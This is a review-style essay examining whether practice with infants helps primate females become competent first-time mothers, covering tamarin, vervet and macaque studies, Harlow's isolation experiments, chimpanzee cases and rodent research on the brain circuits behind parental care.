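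Marmosets and tamarins live in families in which older offspring help carry the younger ones, so a daughter who is still at home when the next litter arrives can get a lot of practice. Tardif, Richter and Carson (1984), in *Effects of sibling‐rearing experience on future reproductive success in two species*, compared mothers who had helped rear younger siblings with mothers who had not. In both common marmosets and cotton-top tamarins, the infants of experienced mothers were more likely to survive. When mothers were inexperienced, 50 to 60% of marmoset infants survived, but no tamarin infants did.

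Tardif and colleagues concluded that cotton-top tamarins need this experience to mother adequately and that marmosets don't. The claim about tamarins is stronger than a run of failures can support. If an inexperienced tamarin had a 50% chance of raising an infant, five such mothers would all fail only about 3% of the time, so even a handful of failures is unlikely to be just bad luck. But if ten mothers all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. The calculation also has to count mothers rather than infants, because tamarins usually have twins and a mother who rejects one newborn may well reject the other.

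Tardif and colleagues also found that tamarin fathers' experience with younger siblings did not affect whether their offspring survived. This is surprising if the experience teaches animals how to carry infants, since adult males do most of the carrying in this family of monkeys. One explanation is that experience mainly affects how a mother responds to a newborn in its first hours, when she has to let it climb onto her and suckle. In that case, the tamarins may have gained motivation or tolerance more than skill. Alternatively, the study may have included too few inexperienced fathers to reveal a difference.

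French and colleagues also reported in 1996 that experience as an allomother improved the survival of first-time mothers' infants in three captive species of lion tamarin. They measured survival over the first 30 days, which covers deaths from failures to bond, hold or nurse, but ends before weaning and before infants first try to move about alone. The benefit matters to natural selection only if the additional infants that survive the first month also reach adulthood.

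Dunayer and Berman write that in marmosets and tamarins, the infants of first-time mothers with caregiving practice often, but not always, survive better. They cite a later paper by Tardif, Carson and Gangaware (1992) as an exception. Tardif also led the study with the most dramatic result in favour of practice, so the disagreement is hard to attribute to rival laboratories with different expectations.

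### Barbary and bonnet macaques

In *Infant handling by female Barbary macaques (Macaca sylvanus) at Affenberg Salem*, Paul and Kuester (1996) studied three groups of monkeys that roam a large enclosure in Germany. Females who had never given birth handled infants significantly more often than mothers did, as the learning-to-mother hypothesis predicts. But their handling experience had no effect on whether their own first live-born infants survived. Leaving out stillbirths was sensible because a mother's skill at handling infants can't prevent them.

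They also tested the main rival explanations and found little support for most of them. Females preferred to handle the infants of close relatives, but infants who received more handling did not survive better, and their mothers did not breed faster. Mothers rarely handled the handler's infants in return. Some infants died because a female kept them from their mothers, which Paul and Kuester call "aunting to death", but the deaths didn't follow the pattern expected if females were trying to harm competitors. Limited evidence suggested that females sometimes use infants to form alliances.

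Paul and Kuester concluded that handling is a by-product of strong selection for bonding between mother and infant. Their most persuasive evidence is that the keenest handlers were females who had lost an infant early. Such a female is in a maternal state but has no infant to care for, and she needs practice less than a juvenile does because she has already given birth. They also point out that females handled infants mostly in the infant's first month, but this is weaker evidence because almost any explanation predicts it if newborns are especially attractive.

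Only handling before a female's first birth can count as practice for it. If researchers counted handling over her whole life, females who lost their firstborns would have high counts because of the loss, and practice would appear to increase infant deaths. In the Tibetan macaques the bias ran the other way, because mothers could bridge only while their infants were alive, which would make practice appear to improve survival.

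Silk's 1999 study of bonnet macaques produced an even less favourable result. She found no relationship between a female's earlier handling and her success at raising an infant, and the few young females whose firstborns survived had handled infants less often than the others. With so few survivors, one or two animals could have produced the difference, so it doesn't show that handling makes bonnet macaques worse mothers. If handling does have this effect, a possible explanation is that females who handle infants often may partly be practising rough treatment, since Silk had earlier described kidnapping and abuse of infants in this species.

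### Does practice work only where juveniles carry infants?

Dunayer and Berman suggest that the macaque results may not contradict the others, because juvenile macaques, unlike young vervets and tamarins, rarely get to carry infants.

The shares compiled by Ross and MacLarnon give a rough idea of how much carrying by non-mothers differs between species. If an infant is carried for ten hours a day, non-mothers carry it for about 23 minutes in an average macaque species, two hours in vervets and their relatives, and over six hours in marmosets and tamarins. A single juvenile does only part of that carrying. The table lists these shares alongside the results of the follow-up studies.

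| Species | Average share of carrying by non-mothers in its group | First infants of practised mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarins | 63.2% | Survived better; no infants of unpractised mothers survived |
| Common marmosets | 63.2% | Survived better; 50 to 60% survived without practice |
| Lion tamarins (three species) | 63.2% | Survived better over 30 days |
| Vervets | 19.6% | Survived better |
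| Barbary macaques | 3.9% | No effect |
| Bonnet macaques | 3.9% | No relationship |

The pattern fits the suggestion, apart from the 1992 exception, but it's weaker than it looks. The table has six rows but compares only three kinds of monkey, because marmosets and tamarins are one family and the two macaques belong to one genus. A single null result assigned at random among three kinds would fall on the macaques one time in three, whereas two null results assigned at random among six independent rows would both fall on the macaques one time in 15. Macaques also differ from the other two kinds in many ways besides carrying, including how protective their mothers are and how strict their hierarchies are.

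Marmosets and tamarins both carry other animals' infants a lot, yet inexperienced marmosets managed fairly well and inexperienced cotton-top tamarins failed completely. So the amount of carrying may determine how much a juvenile can learn, but we can't infer from it how much she needs to learn. A species in which mothers do well without practice could show no benefit from it, however much its juveniles carry infants.

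Leaf-eating monkeys such as langurs and colobus monkeys don't provide the best test of whether practice helps, even though mothers hand over their infants within hours of birth. Dunayer and Berman explain that nearly every young female in these species has handled infants by the time she gives birth, so researchers have no unpractised group for comparison. Researchers could still compare females who carried infants for many hours with females who carried them for a few. But if most of the learning happens in the first few hours, both groups would do equally well and practice would seem useless.

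A better test of the suggestion would compare juveniles of the same species. Some macaque juveniles probably carry infants, especially those of their mothers and older sisters. If macaques can learn but usually lack the opportunity, juveniles who carried infants for longest should be more likely to raise their firstborns successfully, even if the number of times they touched an infant doesn't predict their success. Silk's results don't support this idea, but a count of all handling could easily hide a benefit of carrying.

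### How many mothers a test needs

Survival is a crude measure, because each mother contributes only one firstborn and it either lives or dies. Suppose that 60% of unpractised mothers' firstborns survive and that practice raises this to 80%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which gives the constants 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula. The number of mothers needed in each group is then

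(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 ≈ 78

A study would need about 80 practised and 80 unpractised first-time mothers to detect a benefit that most biologists would call large. The next table gives the numbers of mothers needed to detect other differences. These are rounded except in the top row, which comes from an exact test because the formula is inaccurate for small groups.

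| Firstborn survival without practice | With practice | Mothers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 12 |
| 60% | 80% | 80 |
| 60% | 70% | 350 |
| 90% | 95% | 430 |

The top row is close to the figures quoted for Fairbanks's vervets. A dozen females of each kind would be enough to detect a benefit that large, so a study of a modest captive colony could well find one. The bottom row represents a well-fed colony where most firstborns survive anyway. Researchers there would be unlikely to detect a benefit from practice even if it halved the death rate.

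Field studies record first births slowly. The mangabey project recorded 12 in nine years across four groups, and at that rate it would take 120 years to reach 160. The Tibetan macaque study had five firstborns. Even a study with 20 mothers in each comparison group would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%.

Paul and Kuester's three groups of Barbary macaques probably included a couple of dozen first-time mothers, so their null result is reasonable evidence against a benefit as large as the one quoted for vervets. It is much weaker evidence against a gain of ten percentage points. Natural selection could still favour a gain that size, since it acts over thousands of births, while a field study might include only twenty.

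Small samples make the positive results less reliable too. With 20 mothers in each group, survival rates have to differ by about 28 percentage points to reach significance. If practice adds 20 points, any significant benefit found in a study of that size will be an overestimate. Any benefits to vervets and tamarins are therefore probably smaller than reported.

Researchers could learn more from each mother by measuring her skill directly, for example by timing how long she lets the infant suckle or counting how often she carries it upside down. If skill follows a bell curve and an infant survives when its mother's skill passes some threshold, a rise in survival from 60% to 80% corresponds to a shift in skill of 0.59 standard deviations. A perfect measure of skill would detect that shift with about 45 mothers in each group, instead of the 80 needed when comparing survival alone. Real measures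 are noisier, but they would also help to show whether practice had changed the mother's skill or her motivation.

### Who becomes a keen handler

A larger sample wouldn't solve the other main problem, which is that juveniles who handle a lot of infants may differ from the rest in ways that would make them better mothers anyway. An invented example shows how serious this can be. Suppose that handling has no effect, and that half of juvenile females are in good condition and half in poor condition. Of those in good condition, 80% become keen handlers and 80% later raise their firstborns. Of those in poor condition, 20% become keen handlers and 50% later raise their firstborns.

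Keen handlers: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 74% of firstborns survive

Other females: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 56% of firstborns survive

The keen handlers do 18 points better, nearly as large a difference as the benefit a study with 160 mothers could detect. Such a study would probably conclude that practice improves later caregiving.

Condition in early life is a realistic example. *Intergenerational effects of early adversity on survival in wild baboons*, which uses 45 years of records from Amboseli in Kenya, links hardship in a female's early life to how well her offspring survive. A juvenile who experienced such hardship may also have less energy for handling other females' infants.

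An unusually strong liking for infants could have the same effect, and so could age at first birth. A female who first gives birth a year later than her peers has had an extra year to grow as well as to handle infants.

Social connections are harder to control for. *Social bonds of female baboons enhance infant survival* (2003) used 16 years of records on wild baboons and found that the infants of more sociable females survived better, whatever the mother's rank. A sociable juvenile probably gets to handle more infants, because mothers trust her, and later has more companions around her own infant. But handling might also help her gain those companions. If so, it would improve her firstborn's survival even if it taught her nothing about mothering. A survival study can't distinguish this from a gain in skill, and controlling for the number of companions a mother has would remove a real benefit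 of handling.

Nearly all of these differences would make handlers look better than they are. This makes the positive results less convincing than their statistics suggest and the null results slightly more convincing. For example, Barbary macaques handled close relatives' infants most, so frequent handlers probably tended to come from large families, which could have helped to protect their firstborns. Paul and Kuester still found no advantage for frequent handlers.

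The marmoset and tamarin comparison is less open to these objections than the vervet one. It is closer to an experiment because whether a captive tamarin grows up with younger siblings depends mostly on how often her parents breed and when keepers move her, not on how much she likes infants. But a daughter who is moved before the next litter also loses time with her parents and the chance to watch them care for newborns. If her own infants later die, the reason may be that she lacked practice at giving care, a model to watch, or a normal upbringing.

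Keepers could separate the effect of giving care from those of upbringing and watching others. They would leave daughters with their families until adulthood and let only some of them, chosen at random, carry the new infants while the others watched. Both groups would then have the same upbringing and similar chances to learn by watching, so any difference in how they treated their firstborns would come from having given care.

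## Primates raised without mothers, companions or infants

Follow-up studies cannot rule out that keen young handlers would have been better mothers anyway. Researchers can avoid that problem by controlling how each female is raised. From the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin did this with rhesus macaques, and the females they raised alone became poor mothers. These "motherless mothers" are the best-known evidence that monkeys have to learn to mother. But we can learn little from them about the effect of practice with infants, because they had also missed almost every other kind of social experience.

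### Harlow's motherless mothers

*Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* defines the two degrees of isolation that Harlow's group used. In total isolation, an infant grows up in a cage where it can't see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. In partial isolation, it lives alone in a cage but can see, hear and smell other monkeys. Under both conditions, it has no other monkey to cling to, play with or carry.

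In 1964, Seay, Alexander and Harlow compared mothers who had grown up in the wild with deprived mothers, whom researchers had taken from their own mothers at birth and kept from early contact with peers. Arling and Harlow (1967), in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, repeated the comparison with two main changes. They observed the mothers for longer and balanced the groups by infant sex, so that a chance excess of sons in one group could not explain the result. In both experiments, the deprived mothers were "distinctly deficient" in basic maternal behaviour.

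Bard (2002) explains in *Primate Parenting* that a newborn rhesus can already cling, climb up its mother's body and suckle, so it can survive with little help from her as long as she doesn't pull it off. Harlow's group distinguished adequate mothers from indifferent ones, who ignored their infants, and abusive ones, who attacked them. A female who won't let an infant cling to her lacks tolerance for it, however skilled she is at carrying, so neither indifference nor abuse looks much like clumsiness.

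The deprivation also harmed the next generation. Arling and Harlow found that the infants of deprived mothers played less with their peers, showed less normal sexual behaviour and were more aggressive than the infants of wild-raised mothers.

A female who grows up in the wild has a mother, companions to play with, the sight of other mothers caring for infants, and usually infants to handle. Harlow's deprived females had at most a view of other monkeys. Because the experiments compared only females who had all four kinds of experience with females who had almost none, the deprived females' failures don't show that they needed practice with infants in particular.

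Isolation also damaged much more than mothering. Many isolated females would not mate normally, so Harlow used a restraining frame to force matings. A female who can't bear a male's touch will probably not tolerate a newborn clinging to her belly. She would have to get used to contact before practice at carrying infants could help her.

Some motherless mothers improved with their second infants. Ruppenthal and colleagues published a ten-year review of these females in 1976. According to Bard, a mother treated her second infant significantly better if her first had stayed with her for at least two days. Two days is little time to learn to carry and nurse an infant, but it may be enough to get used to one. This would be learning from giving care, though after the first birth rather than before it.

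The two-day result is weaker if staff removed infants that were in danger, because the mothers who kept theirs for two days were then probably milder from the start. Some improvement was also likely without any special recovery. In a Japanese breeding colony where staff rated mothers after 3,266 deliveries between 1982 and 2004, mothering improved most between the first birth and the second. The quality of care a mother had received in infancy made no significant difference there.

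### Companions instead of a mother

Later researchers raised motherless infants with companions of their own age. The females had no younger infants to carry, but they became much better mothers than females raised in isolation. Ruppenthal and colleagues found this in 1976, and Champoux and colleagues (1992) and Novak and Sackett (2006) added support. Many researchers concluded that isolation, rather than the absence of a mother, had caused most of the harm. Kemps and colleagues found in 1989 that female Java macaques, close relatives of rhesus macaques, needed only extensive contact with peers to become adequate mothers.

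These results count against a strong version of the learning-to-mother hypothesis, in which no monkey can care for her first infant without having handled others. But peers raised together from birth are infants themselves and spend much of their time clinging to each other. A female raised this way has felt a small, furry body against her own for months, so a newborn's touch is not strange to her, even though she hasn't practised carrying one.

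Females raised with companions still did not mother entirely normally. Bard notes that Champoux and colleagues found differences in maternal behaviour between females with different upbringings. *Multigenerational Social Housing and Group-Rearing Enhance Female Reproductive Success* (Rox, Waasdorp and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that peer-reared mothers more often hold their infants upside down or facing outwards, which can keep an infant from reaching the breast. Peer-reared females seem willing to hold an infant but less able to hold it properly.

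Rox and colleagues also analysed breeding records from a Dutch primate centre, which come closer to testing the effect of practice than Harlow's experiments do. They compared females living in family groups, 35 of whom had grown up differently from the rest. Four of the 35 were hand-reared, but the other 31 had spent their first year with their mothers and then moved to a group of monkeys their own age. Those 31 had received care and had companions, but they had missed growing up among families with new infants every year, where they could have watched mothers and handled their young.

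The offspring of these 35 females were less likely to survive to the age of one than those of females who, like their mothers, had grown up in ordinary groups (P = 0.04). Another 120 females had grown up in family groups but had peer- or hand-reared mothers. Their offspring survived about as well as those of the other group-reared females (P = 0.37), so growing up among infants may matter more than having a mother with a normal upbringing.

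Support from relatives could also explain this pattern. The centre began its family groups in 1996 by putting unrelated adults together, and many of the peer-reared females were probably among these founders. Unlike females born in the group, they would have had no mothers or sisters there to back them. The groups may also have been less stable in their early years. The peer- and hand-reared females were on average almost 14 when their records began, while those with two generations of group upbringing were about four, but Rox and colleagues found no effect of age on reproductive success.

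In another study of captive rhesus, Dettmer and colleagues compared mother-reared females with females raised in nursery groups (described in Patterson, Hinde and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of early life adversity on maternal effort and glucocorticoids*). Both groups were equally likely to conceive and produce a live infant, but the infants of mother-reared females were more likely to survive their first month. Those infants were also healthier, but only if their own mothers raised them. If the nursery had harmed a female's womb or eggs, her infants should have been less healthy whoever raised them, so the difference probably comes from how the mothers behaved after the birth.

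### Watching infants and touching them

The experiment that best separates the effect of watching infant care from the effect of giving it used only 13 rhesus females. In *Adequate mothering by partially isolated rhesus monkeys after observation of maternal care*, Dienske and colleagues (1980) left each female with her mother for about four months, then caged her alone in a room where she could see other monkeys. Only some of the females could see mothers caring for infants.

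The females who had never seen mothers with infants neglected their firstborns. Those who had watched mothers accepted their infants but at first held them in abnormal positions. Only the females who had lived in a natural group for two or three years both accepted their infants and held them normally. These females had probably watched mothers and carried younger monkeys, but Dienske and colleagues inferred this rather than measuring it.

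The result suggests that watching care makes a female willing to accept an infant, and that she usually needs to touch infants to learn how to hold one. It also helps explain why four months with a mother were not enough. A very young infant spends much of its time on its mother's belly, so it sees little of how a mother handles a newborn. Dienske and colleagues concluded that a female has to watch maternal care after about four months of age.

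With 13 females split between conditions, one or two unusual animals could have changed the result. Group life also provides much more than infants to carry, so normal holding might come from general experience of physical contact. Still, the females who had watched mothers and those who had not differed in little besides what they could see. If the finding is right, Harlow's partially isolated females may have varied depending on whether a nursing mother happened to be in the same room.

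The table compares what the rhesus females had experienced before they bred.

| Upbringing | Own mother | Companions to touch | Sight of mothers with infants | Younger infants to touch | Later mothering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated from birth | None | None | Little or none | None | Distinctly deficient |
| With peers from birth | None | Yes | Little or none | None | Much better than after isolation, but with some faults |
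| Caged alone, no mothers in view | 4 months | None after 4 months | None after 4 months | None | Neglected firstborns |
| Caged alone, mothers in view | 4 months | None after 4 months | Yes | None | Accepted firstborns but held them abnormally at first |
| Moved to peers at one year | 12 months | Yes | Mostly in the first year | Probably few | Fewer offspring survived than in group-reared females |
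| Natural group life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Accepted infants and held them normally |

Either companions or a view of mothers was usually enough to prevent outright rejection. Bard describes rhesus mothers who had never seen a newborn pulling the clinging infant off, and isolation-reared Japanese macaques backing away from their own infants and threatening them. Fear of the unfamiliar would explain this behaviour well. It would also explain why companions and a view of mothers can each prevent it, since both make newborns less strange.

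Holding an infant properly seems to require more specific experience, since females raised with only companions and females who could only watch mothers both made mistakes. Handling other females' infants would help most with this skill, because a juvenile who carries infants gets used to them and learns to position them at the same time.

### Monkey mothers and soft toys

Observations by the Harvard neurobiologist Margaret Livingstone suggest that inexperienced monkeys are drawn to infants, even if females have to get used to newborns. Livingstone studies vision in macaques and sometimes removes newborns from their mothers for that research. In a 2022 interview with Harvard Medical School, she said that a macaque called Venus gave birth to a stillborn infant in 2013 and became distressed when Livingstone took the body away. Livingstone offered her a stuffed toy mouse, and Venus grabbed it,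 calmed down and was still holding it the next day.

Livingstone later published eight observations of five mothers. Three of them, over five births, picked up a soft toy and carried it for weeks or months, mostly against their chests. One chose a stuffed animal over a hard baby doll, and another chose a stuffed animal over a hard rubber toy. The other two mothers showed no distress at losing their infants and ignored the toys. One mother who had held a toy since the morning of the birth kept the toy when Livingstone tried to give her infant back later that day.

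Livingstone concluded that a macaque mother bonds with the first soft thing she touches after giving birth, and learns to recognise her infant later. She had expected mothers to recognise a baby monkey by sight, since macaques are very good at telling faces apart. Harlow had found that softness also matters to infant monkeys, which preferred a soft artificial mother to a hard one that gave milk.

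The mothers' adoption of toys is good evidence that a simple cue can start maternal behaviour, but weaker evidence that the response is inborn. These mothers had lived with other monkeys and may have held infants before. To show that the response needs no experience, researchers would have to find it in females who had never touched an infant or a companion. The observations were also unplanned, and about half of the mothers given toys over the years didn't adopt them.

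Females raised in isolation may have an inborn attraction to soft touch and still reject infants, if fear can overpower that attraction. A newborn grips, squirms and screams, while a toy mouse lies still, so a female who has never had a living thing cling to her might accept the toy and throw off the infant. If so, early experience would only have to remove the fear that blocks her motivation to care, not create the motivation.

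None of this bears much on skill. A mother can hold a stuffed animal upside down for a month without harming it.

### Chimpanzees raised by their mothers

A frightened rhesus mother endangers her infant by pushing it away, but a chimpanzee mother can lose hers just by failing to act. A newborn chimpanzee can't support its own weight for at least two months, so its mother has to pick it up and cradle it. Bard found that competent chimpanzee mothers cradled their newborns over 80% of the time.

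This can happen even to a mother who seems to care, as it did to Barbara, a chimpanzee born at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta. Her mother, Sonia, raised her gently and well. Barbara lived with other adults and mated normally. When she gave birth to her first infant, Winston, in 1987, staff expected her to be a good mother. She stayed close to him, leaned over him and became upset when he cried, but never picked him up. After a few hours, staff took him to the nursery because he would otherwise have died.

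They then gave her Conan, a one-year-old whose mother was elsewhere. He avoided her for two or three days and then rushed into her arms. Over the next three to five months, Barbara began to cradle him, let him nurse and gather him up before she moved. Three years later, she gave birth to a second infant, Kevin, and picked him up and cradled him at once.

Barbara's case refutes the claim that being well mothered is always enough for a female to know how to care for an infant. It can't establish that she needed the practice with Conan, because by the time Kevin was born she was also older and had already given birth once. Bard's reading is still plausible. Barbara seemed as motivated with Winston as with Conan, but she didn't know how to pick an infant up. Conan could climb into her arms by himself, so she could learn what holding an infant felt like before she had to pick one up.

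Bard also checked whether mother-reared chimpanzees generally make better mothers. She classified 30 females who had given birth at Yerkes between 1987 and 1992 as good, marginal or poor mothers. Good mothers cradled their infants and cared for them well enough to keep them. Marginal mothers held and nursed their infants at first but had lost them to the nursery by three months. Poor mothers did not cradle their infants. Fourteen of the females were mother-reared, including some who had probably been born in the wild, and 16 had grown up in the nursery.

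Bard found no relationship between a female's upbringing and her mothering. If marginal mothers are counted as poor, her totals and chi-square value of 1.43 are consistent only with 4 of the 14 mother-reared females and 8 of the 16 nursery-reared females being good mothers. The mother-reared females seem to have done somewhat worse, though the difference could easily be chance. At the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, mother-rearing improves the success rate by about 13 percentage points. If a female's rating changed between births, Bard used the better one, so Barbara would count as a good mother despite what happened to Winston.

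A mother's care may still be important for chimpanzees. In the wild, where females raised by their mothers also grow up among siblings and other infants, most seem to become competent mothers. Captive females raised by their mothers often lived in small groups, sometimes only with adults. Bard cites several surveys in which females raised under such conditions were unlikely to become competent mothers. Growing up around infants seems to be important too.

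Companions of the same age do not seem to give chimpanzees the experience they need to care for infants either. From the 1970s, Yerkes raised its nursery chimpanzees in peer groups, usually from before four months of age. Most of them grew up to behave fairly normally and mate without difficulty, but many could not keep an infant alive for a year. In rhesus macaques, growing up with peers largely restored adequate mothering. Chimpanzees may need more specific experience because their newborns are much more helpless than macaque newborns.

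The most direct evidence for the effect of that experience comes from Hannah and Brotman (1990), whose work Bard describes. They let ten chimpanzees who were pregnant for the first time interact with infants before giving birth. Nine of the ten raised their own infants successfully, while none of eight females without such contact did. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 2,400 trials.

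Bard regards the result as apparently conclusive, but the size of the effect is doubtful. At Yerkes, 12 of the 30 females were good mothers. If each of Hannah and Brotman's eight unexposed females had had the same 40% chance, all eight would have failed only about 2% of the time:

0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017

The Yerkes figure is generous because it counts each female's best result, and first-time mothers would do worse. It still suggests that the eight may have had other disadvantages. Bard doesn't describe how Hannah and Brotman decided which females met infants, but she notes that such projects often depend on the female having a suitable temperament. A calm, responsive female might have been easier to introduce to an infant and more likely to care for her own.

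Contact with infants could also have helped by getting these chimpanzees used to infants, by letting them practise holding them, or both. A comparison with females who had no such contact can't separate the two. Even so, this project is the strongest evidence in primates that experience with infants before the first birth can make the difference between success and failure, because the experience came so shortly before the outcome and the groups differed so much.

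Bard considers hands-on experience the crucial factor and watching alone insufficient. She argues that familiarity with infants is not enough, partly because some chimpanzees still mother badly after several births and some even get worse. But mothers who get worse after caring for an infant also count against the idea that practice is enough.

Katrina, a three-year-old juvenile, complicates Bard's view in another way. She had grown up in the Yerkes nursery, where she had seen younger infants but never touched one. When Bard's team introduced her to Duff, a one-year-old, she hugged the infant gently, lay on her back and pulled it higher onto her chest. She might have learned to hug from her human caregivers or peers. Still, she held Duff this way at once, which Barbara, an adult raised by her own mother, had not managed with a newborn. Bard allows that Katrina might have become a good mother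 anyway.

A female's situation at the time of birth matters too. Captive gorilla mothers who live alone often treat their newborns badly, but Nadler found that they treat them much better if at least the male stays with them. Rhesus mothers who have raised infants well in a group may abuse their infants when confined to a small cage without companions. This abuse could be mistaken for the result of a poor upbringing or lack of practice.

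### Abuse, neglect and hard early lives

Harlow's categories of indifferent and abusive mothers describe problems with different causes. *Risk Factors for Infant Abuse and Neglect in Group-Living Rhesus Monkeys* examined 29 years of records from a large population. Neglect occurred mostly among first-time mothers, did not run in families and did not recur with later infants. Abuse was concentrated in 8 of 57 families, and abusive mothers abused one infant after another.

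Bard reports that monkey mothers with little or no experience of handling infants are more likely to neglect their own, but that earlier experience does not affect the risk of abuse. Neglect also declines once a mother has had an infant, so practice might prevent it. Abusive mothers, however, go on to abuse their next infant despite having had plenty of practice with the first.

Infant abuse could run in rhesus monkey families because daughters inherit a violent temperament or because they grow up with violent mothers. Maestripieri (2005), in *Early experience affects the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in rhesus monkeys*, separated these explanations by cross-fostering (giving a newborn to another female to raise). A cross-fostered daughter should resemble her birth mother if abuse is inherited, and her foster mother if it comes from experience.

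Maestripieri followed the females until they had infants of their own and found that abuse was passed on through early experience, not genes. *Long-Term Alterations of Glucocorticoid Receptor Expression and CD4+ T Cells* (2025) defines this abuse as violence that causes an infant pain and distress, such as dragging, crushing or throwing it. Abusive mothers also often push the infant away when it tries to reach them.

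The cross-fostering results are better evidence that being cared for matters than anything in Harlow's experiments, because the fostered females had mothers, companions and infants around them and differed mainly in how their mothers treated them. But a daughter raised by an abusive mother may also watch her drag and crush younger siblings, so cross-fostering does not separate the effects of being abused from the effects of seeing abuse.

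Less extreme styles of mothering also run in families. Captive vervet mothers who had more contact with their own mothers during infancy had more contact with their infants, according to *Intergenerational transmission of maternal behavioral traits in mice*. These vervets were not cross-fostered, so genes could account for the resemblance.

In wild baboons, a female's hard early life can endanger her infants without making her less willing to care for them. Patterson and colleagues studied olive baboons in Kenya and scored each mother's early life on five measures, including whether food was scarce in the year of her birth, how large her group was and whether she lost her mother early. They observed 31 mothers with 34 infants. All the mothers had given birth before, which excludes problems specific to first births.

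Mothers who had experienced more hardship spent more time nursing and carrying their infants, but their infants were more likely to die. These mothers also had higher levels of glucocorticoids, hormones that rise with stress and food shortage. High rank did not protect them from these effects. Patterson and colleagues suggest that these mothers were in poorer condition and produced less or poorer milk, so their infants had to nurse for longer.

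The survival result is based on ten deaths among 80 infants, but it agrees with the longer records from Amboseli. The olive baboons lost more infants even though they gave them more care, whereas Harlow's females endangered their infants by refusing to care for them. Practice might have helped a clumsy mother, but it could not have increased an undernourished mother's milk supply.

### Objections to isolation experiments

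Harlow's experiments caused severe and lasting suffering, and critics have long argued that they should never have taken place. *Maternal Deprivation Experiments in Psychology* (Stephens, 1986), a critique commissioned by anti-vivisection societies, surveyed over 250 maternal deprivation studies that had used more than 7,000 animals. Stephens found only one clinical application for people, and he thought it worked for reasons other than those the research had suggested. He considered most of the later experiments minor variations on Harlow's. In the foreword, the psychologist Kenneth Shapiro adds that studies of children had already shown how harmful it is to deprive an infant of care.

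Livingstone defends the value of the early experiments. In the first half of the twentieth century, many experts advised parents against showing affection, and hospitals kept parents away from sick and premature babies. She credits Harlow's results, along with studies of children in institutions, with changing these practices. If the experiments hastened the change, that is a serious benefit, but it is hard to know how much they added to the evidence from children. The benefit also does not justify the later variations, which came after the main lesson was clear.

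The objections extend to Livingstone's own laboratory. PETA's *Baby Monkeys Need Their Mothers* condemns her for taking infants from their mothers at birth and for experiments that deprive them of normal vision. Livingstone replies more generally that her team treats its macaques with great care and that research on vision in infant monkeys has helped doctors treat children's eyes. Her observations of mothers with toys did not require her to separate any more infants from their mothers, but they were possible only because she was already removing infants for other research.

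## Rodent experiments on inborn care and the effects of experience

Researchers can avoid the two main problems with the primate evidence by working with mice, rats and voles. Juvenile primates that are keen to handle infants may differ from their peers from the start, but researchers can randomly assign rodents to meet infants or not, which spreads healthy and sociable animals evenly across the groups. They can also withhold only one kind of experience from a rodent, whereas isolated monkeys lose several at once. A female mouse can have her first litter within about three months of her own birth, so following her from youth to motherhood is also practical.

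### What a first-time mother can do without practice

Rat and mouse pups are born hairless with their eyes closed. Without any practice, a first-time mother builds a nest, carries stray pups back to it in her mouth, licks the pups and crouches over them so they can suckle.

The review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reports that female mice in the last days of pregnancy respond to pups as strongly as mothers do. Two ovarian hormones, oestradiol and progesterone, cause much of this response, and the order in which they act matters. In rats without ovaries, a lower dose of oestradiol brings on care if the rat has first had progesterone for four to ten days. Birth itself adds less than one might expect. Rats that deliver by Caesarean section still care for their pups, though they retrieve them more slowly and groom them less, and oxytocin partly corrects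 this.

Both ovarian hormones act on the medial preoptic area, a small region of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, traced much of parenting to cells there that make the signalling molecule galanin. They used a virus to deliver a toxin that killed about 60% of these cells. Virgin females that lost more than half of these cells stopped caring for pups, and many attacked them. Three weeks after mating, when male mice normally act as fathers, 14% of males with losses that large cared for pups, compared with 75% of their littermates.

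The littermates had received the same virus but lacked the gene that switched on the toxin. Pups in a litter inherit that gene at random, so the comparison is nearly as good as a randomised trial.

In the reverse experiment, Wu and colleagues activated galanin cells in virgin male mice, which usually attack pups. They made the cells sensitive to light and switched them on whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. Six males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 with it, when they groomed the pups instead. These males had never been fathers, so they evidently didn't need that experience to know how to groom a pup. The light did not make them retrieve pups or build nests, so other cells may also be needed for the rest of the behaviour.

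Pregnancy changes how the galanin cells work. Jamieson and Kohl report that oestradiol lowers the cells' background firing while making them easier to excite, and that progesterone adds connections from other cells. The galanin cells then fire less overall but respond more strongly and selectively to pups. Deleting either hormone's receptor in these cells alone prevents the increase in care that pregnancy normally brings.

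### Separate cells for wanting and doing

In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that the galanin cells form separate pools, each sending signals to a different part of the brain. They used light to switch on individual pools while mice interacted with pups. To measure motivation, they put a barrier between the mouse and the pups and counted how often the mouse climbed over it.

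| Where the pool sends its signals | Effect of switching it on |
|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, which helps to produce movements | More grooming of pups, but no more barrier crossings |
| Ventral tegmental area, part of the reward system | More barrier crossings, but no more grooming |
| Medial amygdala, which processes social smells | Less interest in or aggression towards adult intruders, but no change in grooming or barrier crossing |

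Silencing the first two pools had the opposite effects. The brain therefore controls how an animal cares for an infant and its drive to reach one at least partly separately, which supports treating maternal competence and maternal motivation as different things. A drive to reach infants also isn't always a drive to care for them. Switching on the reward pool made virgin males climb the barrier more often, but they then attacked the pups.

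*Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (2025) narrows the search further, to a core group of cells that carry both galanin and the receptor for the hormone calcitonin. Jamieson and Kohl also describe a group of cells in a neighbouring region that promotes attacks on pups. The two groups inhibit each other, so a small shift in the balance between them can switch an animal between aggression and care.

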